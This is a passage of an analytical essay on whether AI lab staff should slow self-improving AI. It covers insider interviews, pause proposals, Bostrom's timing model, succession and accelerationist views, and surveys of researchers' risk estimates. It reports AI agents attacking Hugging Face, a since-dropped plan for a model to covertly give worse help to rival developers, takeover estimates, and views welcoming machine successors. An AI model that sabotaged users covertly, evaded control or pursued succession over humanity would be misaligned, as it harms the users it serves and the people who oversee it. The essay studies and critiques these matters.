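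Even laboratories that want to stop together need a way to check that the others have stopped. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, which nobody could reliably detect from a distance. AI self-improvement is even harder to detect, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

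In November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved and suggested that companies use such figures to pace themselves. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text. Companies could compare these figures, but each would be reporting its own.

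### Why insiders stay or leave

The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about these choices. By October 2026 it had filmed 22 interviews and published 12, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. His standard is stricter than Clune's second reason, because it rules out work that makes nobody safer, even if someone else would otherwise do it. Nanda puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high".

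Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe could defend his alignment job at OpenAI in the same way, but he criticizes the industry. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which carries a Reuters report on the videos, he says that frontier laboratories are racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, made the opposite choice. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he left in 2022 to do research that could help policymakers understand how AI might evade human control. In his Palisade interview, he says that AI development needs real government oversight. Ladish and Nanda disagree about where one person can do the most to reduce the risk.

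The case for staying assumes that careful employees have influence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Reuters that before she left in 2024, the organisation was dividing further into separate groups and it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. Others in the videos said that laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. An employee in that position may barely change how the company behaves while still helping it go faster.

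Viewers have reasons to be careful with the videos. Mary Phuong of DeepMind tells them to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her salary could lead her to play down the danger so that she can keep working there, or to exaggerate the technology's power because that makes her employer look important. Palisade says that it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic shortly before the videos, and one of the people it interviewed was its own founder, Ladish.

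Palisade also acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed tended to have something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show what reasons some insiders give, but not how many of their colleagues agree. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, says that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, the people with the most power to slow the work down have stayed at the company despite being among the most worried.

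### The letter and the essay

Each laboratory says it cannot slow down because the others won't. But in 2026, many leaders of these laboratories said they wanted to slow down. Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that more than 1,000 people signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July. The letter warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta.

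Thompson observes that most of the letter's signatories then went back to work and built more powerful AI. People would behave this way if they all preferred a joint stop but did not trust one another to keep to it, or if they had signed because signing had no downside for them. We cannot tell from the letter alone which explanation is right.

Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thought that an extra year or two, if researchers used it to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the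 risk.

He proposed that each frontier laboratory give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first of these steps, giving evaluators access, without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

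Altman's reply is some evidence that one company's decision can change another's. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and Zvi says that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. In the payoff example, both attitudes make racing more likely. Trump's belief raises the value of winning, and a government that sees safety proposals as a trick will not trust a promise to stop.

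### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei published his essay. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

Anthropic could give Coxon's work to someone else, and his resignation may have had no effect on its training schedule. But his post about the job received more than 100 million views in a day, and Thompson writes that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules. Replacing Coxon would not undo what he told the public, so his departure could matter even if researchers are as replaceable as the argument assumes.

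Resignations can also affect the people who remain. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Most engineers who resign will get far less attention than Coxon did, but several who object together may have an effect without it. In October 2026, Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside their own companies.

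Coxon is no longer certain that he was right to resign. In a conversation at Stanford that November, he said he had not been convinced that "staying and doing safety research" would have had less impact, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. But he had worked on pretraining. Even if a safety job at Anthropic would have done more good than resigning, that would not mean he should have kept his pretraining job.

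Coxon also admitted that he had kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money", because he liked the money. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. The shares gave him a reason to want OpenAI to succeed, so they were not a motive to exaggerate its dangers.

### Stopping alone

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. He thinks the companies blame their rivals too much. He told Reuters that they are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and could stop on their own. He summarised their idea of pacing as "don't speed up a lot".

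Companies usually answer that if one laboratory stops alone, others will take the lead. Amodei adds that those others could be authoritarian states. As the payoff example showed, even someone who accepts Irving's estimate of the risk could reach this conclusion if they think their rivals would carry on and cause nearly as much danger without them.

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most important work and still stayed close to its main rival, Anthropic, which suggests that a short pause need not put a developer far behind. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In late September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after further incidents with its agents. OpenAI also held back a more powerful model that month. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi says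 matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind it on another index.

Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining for one of its own models by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He said the delay was not a response to any incident and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

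Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects have continued.

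The delay did not keep Anthropic's newest models off the market. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, points out that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. OpenAI and Google also released new models that month.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large advance. He would accept a delay four to six times as long if his rivals had to accept it too, which gives some idea of how much he thinks competition limits what Anthropic can do alone.

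These measures support Irving's claim that a company can act first. They are weaker evidence about the complete stop he has in mind, since they lasted weeks and covered only some of the work. Nobody knows what would happen to a frontier laboratory that stopped for a year. Its staff and investors might leave for a rival, or its rivals might face pressure to stop too.

Other people who know the companies well also want a larger slowdown. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks development should probably slow down now, until people have the security and governance they need to stop it later.

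If coordination is the main obstacle, the companies should welcome rules that bind their rivals as well as themselves. Amodei called for such rules in his November essay, including powers for regulators to block the training or use of unsafe models. But according to Wiblin, Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to stop a company from training a model. The Commerce Secretary would have had to take a detailed case to a single court in Washington and prove that the risk was imminent. Any order to stop would have expired after 45 days.

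Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI welcomed Amodei's essay but said that Anthropic now "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says the company has supported only one federal bill, which did not do the sensible things Amodei describes. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong rules, but says it could easily prove him wrong by supporting a strong bill.

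In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further than Amodei's proposals. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. An American law would not by itself address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states.

Amodei might not support even a worldwide ban. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. A worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would remove only the first reason. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and suspects he would not.

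Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore accepts that a company should sometimes stop even if others might continue. He and Irving disagree about whether the danger is already great enough to justify stopping, and Zvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would recognise when it is.

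## Values and ideology

Amodei and Irving could settle part of their disagreement by finding out how dangerous AI is. Some disagreements would remain, because two researchers who agree on the chance of a catastrophe can still make opposite decisions if one of them cares more about avoiding it or wants the benefits more.

Under the formula from the first section, a researcher's values affect how much risk she should accept. Suppose she expects a benefit of 0.5 and no gain in safety, and contributes a hundredth of the danger. If she sets the loss from disaster at 1,000, she should stop once the chance of disaster exceeds 5 per cent. If she sets it at 100, she should stop once the chance exceeds 50 per cent. If she sets it at 10, she should carry on even if disaster is certain. Someone who would welcome the end of human control sets the loss below zero, so a higher probability is a reason for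 that person to work faster.

### Asking for a threshold

One simple way to tell values from facts is to ask whether a person would change course if the estimated probability of harm changed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Aaronson would not consider a risk of extinction below 2 per cent, a threshold he calls his "Faust parameter", a good enough reason to halt AI development, because humanity faces many other threats that AI might help with.

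Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, won't name his own threshold but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. If Aaronson shared that estimate, Aaronson's own threshold would commit him to a halt, so any disagreement between them about halting would be mostly about facts.

The test should ask researchers to assume that their decision binds the whole field, because someone who would carry on at any probability may simply believe that stopping achieves nothing. It is also better to ask before the risk estimates change, since people can raise their threshold as the danger grows. The threshold also has to cover a whole course of action. Häggström notes that a company that accepted a 2 per cent risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

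### Delay costs lives

Clune believes that the benefits outweigh the risks because of his hopes for medicine, which many of his colleagues share. Bostrom, a philosopher better known for warning about AI, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

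His simplest model asks when an immediate launch would raise the life expectancy of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

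People could also launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk, at the price of more deaths in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

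The same formula can show how much depends on values. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk falls by a tenth each year. One wants to maximise the remaining life-years of people alive today, as Bostrom's model does, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The other wants only to maximise the chance that humanity survives in the long run. For her, m₀ is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, which both put at 0.1 per cent, and m₁ is zero. The second researcher and her numbers are not from Bostrom's paper.

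| Risk of launching today | Delay that is best for people alive today | Delay that is best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

If the risk today is 20 per cent, one researcher launches when it has fallen to 19 per cent, while another waits until it is below 1 per cent. Binder (2021) found a similar gap in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

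In Bostrom's models, giving less weight to the distant future, or to the thousandth year of a life, generally lengthens the delay, while giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it. He also expects safety research to go fastest once people can study the finished system. The best course in his models is therefore often to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use.

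In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also represent the share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42 if it gave each survivor 1,400 years. Few people would call that a benefit to everyone now alive. Bostrom's later models are more cautious than this one, and he presents none of them as a policy recommendation.

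A more basic objection is that nobody has asked the people at risk for their consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Surgeons also need consent, and Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions this, despite using a surgical analogy. Häggström accepts that nobody could build anything on this scale if every person on Earth had a veto, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

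Someone who favours speed can reply that nobody asked the sick to consent to a delay either. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. This reply is an objection to giving everyone a veto, but not to holding a vote, in which the sick would take part. It also doesn't give a company the authority to decide for them.

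Bostrom doesn't endorse the assumption that only existing people count. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that he would not call it the correct view, or the one he holds all things considered, but that studying one part of ethics at a time can still be useful. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count too, so a researcher who relies on his calculation has to defend leaving them out.

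The argument also assumes that the cures require superintelligence. Bostrom says that waiting 50 years for a safer launch might make sense if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence. Someone who works on self-improving AI mainly to cure disease should therefore be able to explain why a more limited medical system would not be enough.

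### Machines as successors

People who hold the succession view may not see losing control to machines as a loss. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early version of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for people for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as human beings faded away like aged parents. He thought of the machines as humanity's children, so he did not regard this as a disaster.

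Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, set out his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
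4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. The four steps in his argument are all predictions, and they could all be right without giving anyone a reason to help bring it about. He makes a separate value judgement that people should be proud of the arrival of designed minds, which he ranks among the "four great stages of the universe", after dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life. His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, recommends meeting this arrival with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

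Patel answered that kinship is not enough, since Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, that humanity's record is poor, and that being here first should not make people feel entitled to the future. These may be good reasons for modesty about planning the next thousand years, but they are much weaker reasons for trusting a new kind of mind.

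Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his fourth step, in which the most intelligent beings gain power whether or not anyone agrees. If he means both, he has a reason to oppose any succession that most people reject, even one he would find glorious.

People often put Jürgen Schmidhuber in the same group because he talks about a "civilization of machines". He predicted to Schlak that it would follow once robots could operate the tools that only people can handle now. They could then build more robots and improve their own design. Schmidhuber has worked on self-improving AI for more than 30 years and plainly wants the technology to succeed, but he did not tell Schlak that machines should replace people or that it would be good if they did.

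Some people in the AI industry see digital life as a desirable successor to humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled Google's co-founder Larry Page arguing at a party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Page also thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, which Vox covered in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

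People can consistently treat humanity as a stepping stone and insist that intelligent beings matter to the universe, although Futurism sees a contradiction, if they value intelligence or experience in general and not only in its human form. The harder problem is that a machine could be very intelligent and have no experiences. A galaxy full of such machines might do remarkable science that nobody enjoys. Even machines with experiences might want things that no human being, Sutton included, would recognise as worthwhile. A commenter on *The memetics of AI successionism* summarised this worry as "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get".

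A supporter of succession can answer that people should not rule out every possible successor in advance. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* makes this point while accepting that many versions of the idea are obviously bad and that irreversible changes need careful thought. The answer is reasonable, but it is also a reason to wait. If only some machines would be worthy, a supporter needs to know which ones have experiences, and how to give them good values, before they take over. Giving them good values is close to the alignment problem. The usual form of the threshold test doesn't work here, because a higher chance of losing control won't trouble someone who welcomes it. A better test is whether they would stop if they learned that the successor would probably feel nothing.

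### Accelerationism

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, helped launch "effective accelerationism" in 2022 with a set of notes on its principles. He and his co-author held that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, that people should help this process along, and that they owe no special loyalty to biological life. The last point brings the movement close to the succession view.

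The investor Marc Andreessen put more weight on human welfare in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he called it a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved them was held back. Bostrom also counts these deaths, but weighs them against the risk of launching the AI. Andreessen gives no probability of catastrophe at which he would stop, and he describes "existential risk" as one of the names used for a long campaign against technology. By the threshold test, he appears to hold a commitment that no estimate of the danger would change. He might equally think the probability is too low to be worth discussing, in which case he should explain why.

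Even someone who values only growth has reason to worry about a disaster that would end it. The claim that the universe favours energy use doesn't justify dismissing that worry, because a natural tendency, such as the spread of fire, doesn't show what people should do.

The best reply is that attempts to slow AI can backfire. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. An exemption for national security might move the work from companies to the military. Researchers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might build a dangerous apparatus to enforce it. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that going as fast as possible is safer. Bostrom presents them alongside a proposal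 to slow down at the end of development.

The label "accelerationist" is also contested. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström applies it to both Bostrom's paper and Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He objects that Amodei treats pushing ahead with AI capabilities as the only option. Some months later, Amodei was asking the industry to pace itself. Amodei's case suggests that a person can sound like an accelerationist because of their beliefs about rivals and timing, and change course when those beliefs change.

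### Openness

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, thinks the main danger is a few companies keeping self-improvement to themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new model would secretly give less effective help to people developing frontier language models. According to details quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would alter prompts or the model's internal workings, and it expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Its terms of service already banned using the model to develop competing ones, and it said enforcing the ban this way would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested.

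Howard objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own research while promising to sabotage other people's. If a company really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, he wrote, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing. Howard himself doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement, and thinks people should "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

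His definition quickly becomes outdated. If the second-best laboratory can use the best model, it may soon build a better one and move the frontier. It would then have to stop while the others overtook it. His proposal would spread power more evenly, but it might not slow development.

Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come between people and all the information they receive. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* similarly quotes Sutton as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that such control would damage the cooperation on which everything good depends.

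Openness allows more people to do harm. If one user in a million would try to cause a disaster, the chance of having at least one such person is one in 10,000 among 100 users and 63 per cent among a million. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least watch for misuse and cut someone off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. Howard asks only for access, so his proposal doesn't require publishing the weights, which is more dangerous.

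Defenders of openness answer that wide access also helps the people who find and repair weaknesses, and that nobody can check a small group with sole control of a powerful system. The strength of this answer depends on the threat. A programmer can often patch a flaw in software within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Someone could therefore consistently favour open tools for coding and strict limits on tools for biology. Self-improving AI is hard to classify in this way, because nobody can say in advance which abilities it will acquire.

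The threshold test also applies here. Someone who values openness because it reduces total danger should give it up if misuse turns out to be the larger threat, but someone who thinks no company has the right to so much power might accept the extra danger of openness.

### Who is ideological

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, call the whole attempt to build general AI ideological. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace it to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority). They trace these movements, in turn, to 20th-century eugenics. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both help companies avoid responsibility for the harm they already do, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

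A forecast of extinction could be accurate even if everyone who made it belonged to the same movement. Plenty of researchers also work on general AI out of curiosity or for the salary, though Gebru and Torres can reply that an engineer can pursue a goal set by a movement without joining it. They also make an argument that doesn't depend on history, including what they say about eugenics. Engineers normally test a product against its purpose, and nobody can do that properly for a system that is meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building tools for well-defined tasks instead.

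They criticize people who fear general AI as well as people who promote it, which is one reason the two camps of critics are on bad terms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls Aaronson's discovery that the two communities "despise each other".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on no special knowledge. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have no past cases to work from, as insurers do when they predict car accidents. They also have no theory of AI comparable to the theory of motion that astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check how good a person is at judging events of a kind that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded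 that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

Häggström (2025) recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the risk was very small, but still wrote in their report that further work was highly desirable. OpenAI used similar words about GPT-4's ability to copy itself and gather resources, but had no comparable theory for calculating the risk.

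If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Aaronson can't apply his 2 per cent threshold, because he has nothing reliable to compare it with. But people who say not to worry have no special knowledge either. A researcher who carries on is treating the risk as tolerable, whether or not they put a number on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of them, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that the speed of progress is strictly limited.

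Even the wording of survey questions can favour one side. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought that many of its questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explains that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Such questions are fair, but the answers don't show whether respondents think this will happen.

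The Social Science Research Council has published a comparison of stories about AI with religious prophecy, in which a fallen world hears a warning, goes through a trial and faces its possible end. Warnings of extinction fit this pattern well, as do promises that superintelligence will abolish disease after a difficult transition. The resemblance may explain why both forecasts are so gripping, but they still need to be checked against the evidence.

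### Counting the believers

No known survey counts how many AI researchers hold the succession view or call themselves accelerationists. A reader commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten that 5 to 10 per cent of people in AI development would accept machines supplanting humanity, but this is hearsay. A Wall Street Journal essay quoted on Slashdot describes the succession view as a niche position with influential believers.

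The evidence that the view exists inside the frontier laboratories is slightly better. Qureshi introduces a podcast interview with a writer who has had long, off-the-record conversations with researchers there. The motives she encountered included a wish to build humanity's worthy successor, optimism about human life, a belief that technology can't be stopped, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". Anonymity may have made people more candid, but these conversations can't show how common each motive is.

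The views of famous advocates are a poor guide to those of their colleagues. According to Tech Brew (2025), another survey of AI researchers found a wide range of opinion in the field, and its authors complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning it out.

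## How common these views are

Nobody has counted the believers in machine succession, but several groups have asked AI researchers how dangerous they think AI is. AI Impacts has run four such surveys since 2016, the latest in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

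AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 per cent and their mean was 18.3 per cent. Others got one of two slightly different versions, and the mean of all 1,489 answers was 18.2 per cent. Across the three versions, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

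People who quote the median often leave out half of the question. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view was something like a 10 per cent chance that "this technology kills us all", but the question also covered outcomes in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

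Even so, the answers make Clune's position look fairly ordinary. About half of the researchers who replied, all of whom had published AI research the year before, put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 10% or more. Many of them presumably work on things like image recognition or scheduling, and can believe this without thinking that their own work adds to the danger.

AI Impacts also asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Counting the remaining 3 per cent, at most 37 per cent wanted AI to slow down, while 51 per cent saw a risk of 10 per cent or more. If both sets of answers represent the same population, at least 14 per cent of researchers see a risk that high and still prefer a pace no slower than today's.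 They need a reason to go ahead that holds even when the danger is large, such as the benefits.

### Four versions of the question

The previous survey, in 2023, shows how much the wording matters. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the answers of 2,778 researchers, who estimated the chance of a catastrophe in several ways. AI Impacts gives the medians:

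| What respondents estimated | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| "Extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

Each respondent got one of the first three versions at random, and everyone got the fourth. The groups that answered the first three should therefore have differed only by chance.

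The median for the second question was twice as high as for the first, even though the second outcome can't be more likely. Losing control of AI is only one way it could destroy or disempower humanity, since people could also use it for that purpose deliberately. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The 100-year limit should have lowered the median by ruling out later catastrophes, but it left the median unchanged.

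The two surveys can be compared fairly only on the same version of the question. On the first version, the median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the 2023 mean, based on 1,321 answers.

The median probably exaggerates the change because people like round numbers. When many people answer exactly 5 or 10 per cent, a few of them can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents across the three versions gave at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10. Grace and colleagues found that the share in 2023 was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question. Concern therefore seems to have grown somewhat, but saying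 that the perceived risk has doubled would be a poor summary. The share of invited researchers who took part also fell from 15 to 10 per cent, so some of the change may come from who replied.

Asking for a percentage may affect the answer. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those people gave without such prompting. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would probably enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and many respondents entered much higher numbers. This is a good defence of the median, but the experiment suggests that many people have no settled number until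 someone asks for one.

### Why only 3 per cent name extinction

Another large survey seems to show that researchers hardly worry about extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020 to take a survey in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys from 92 countries. 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted each answer into up to three categories.

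| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

More people named hype than existential risk, but the share naming existential risk depends on how answers are categorised. For example, an answer that AI was making high-stakes decisions without being aligned with human interests was counted under "alignment and control". Adding that category and "disempowerment" to existential risk would raise the share to at most 8.4 per cent, still slightly below the share for misinformation.

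This result is compatible with a median risk estimate of 10 per cent because respondents gave a probability in one survey and named their greatest worry in the other. A researcher can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening or she sees it every day in her own work.

AI Impacts' respondents ranked their worries similarly when they rated each one separately. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43 per cent for AI that causes a catastrophe. So more than 40 per cent of researchers can take a danger very seriously even though very few name it when limited to one answer. The two surveys also drew on different groups of researchers, so their percentages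 are not directly comparable.

The combination is still strange, because under the formula in the first section, a 10 per cent chance of losing everyone would outweigh nearly every other harm on the list. Either most researchers don't choose their worries by multiplying a loss by its probability, or they don't fully believe the probabilities they give. O’Donovan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They argue that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain they are, and they see their result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. But a question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. The result would be the same 3 per cent whether everyone else put the risk at zero or at 10 per cent.

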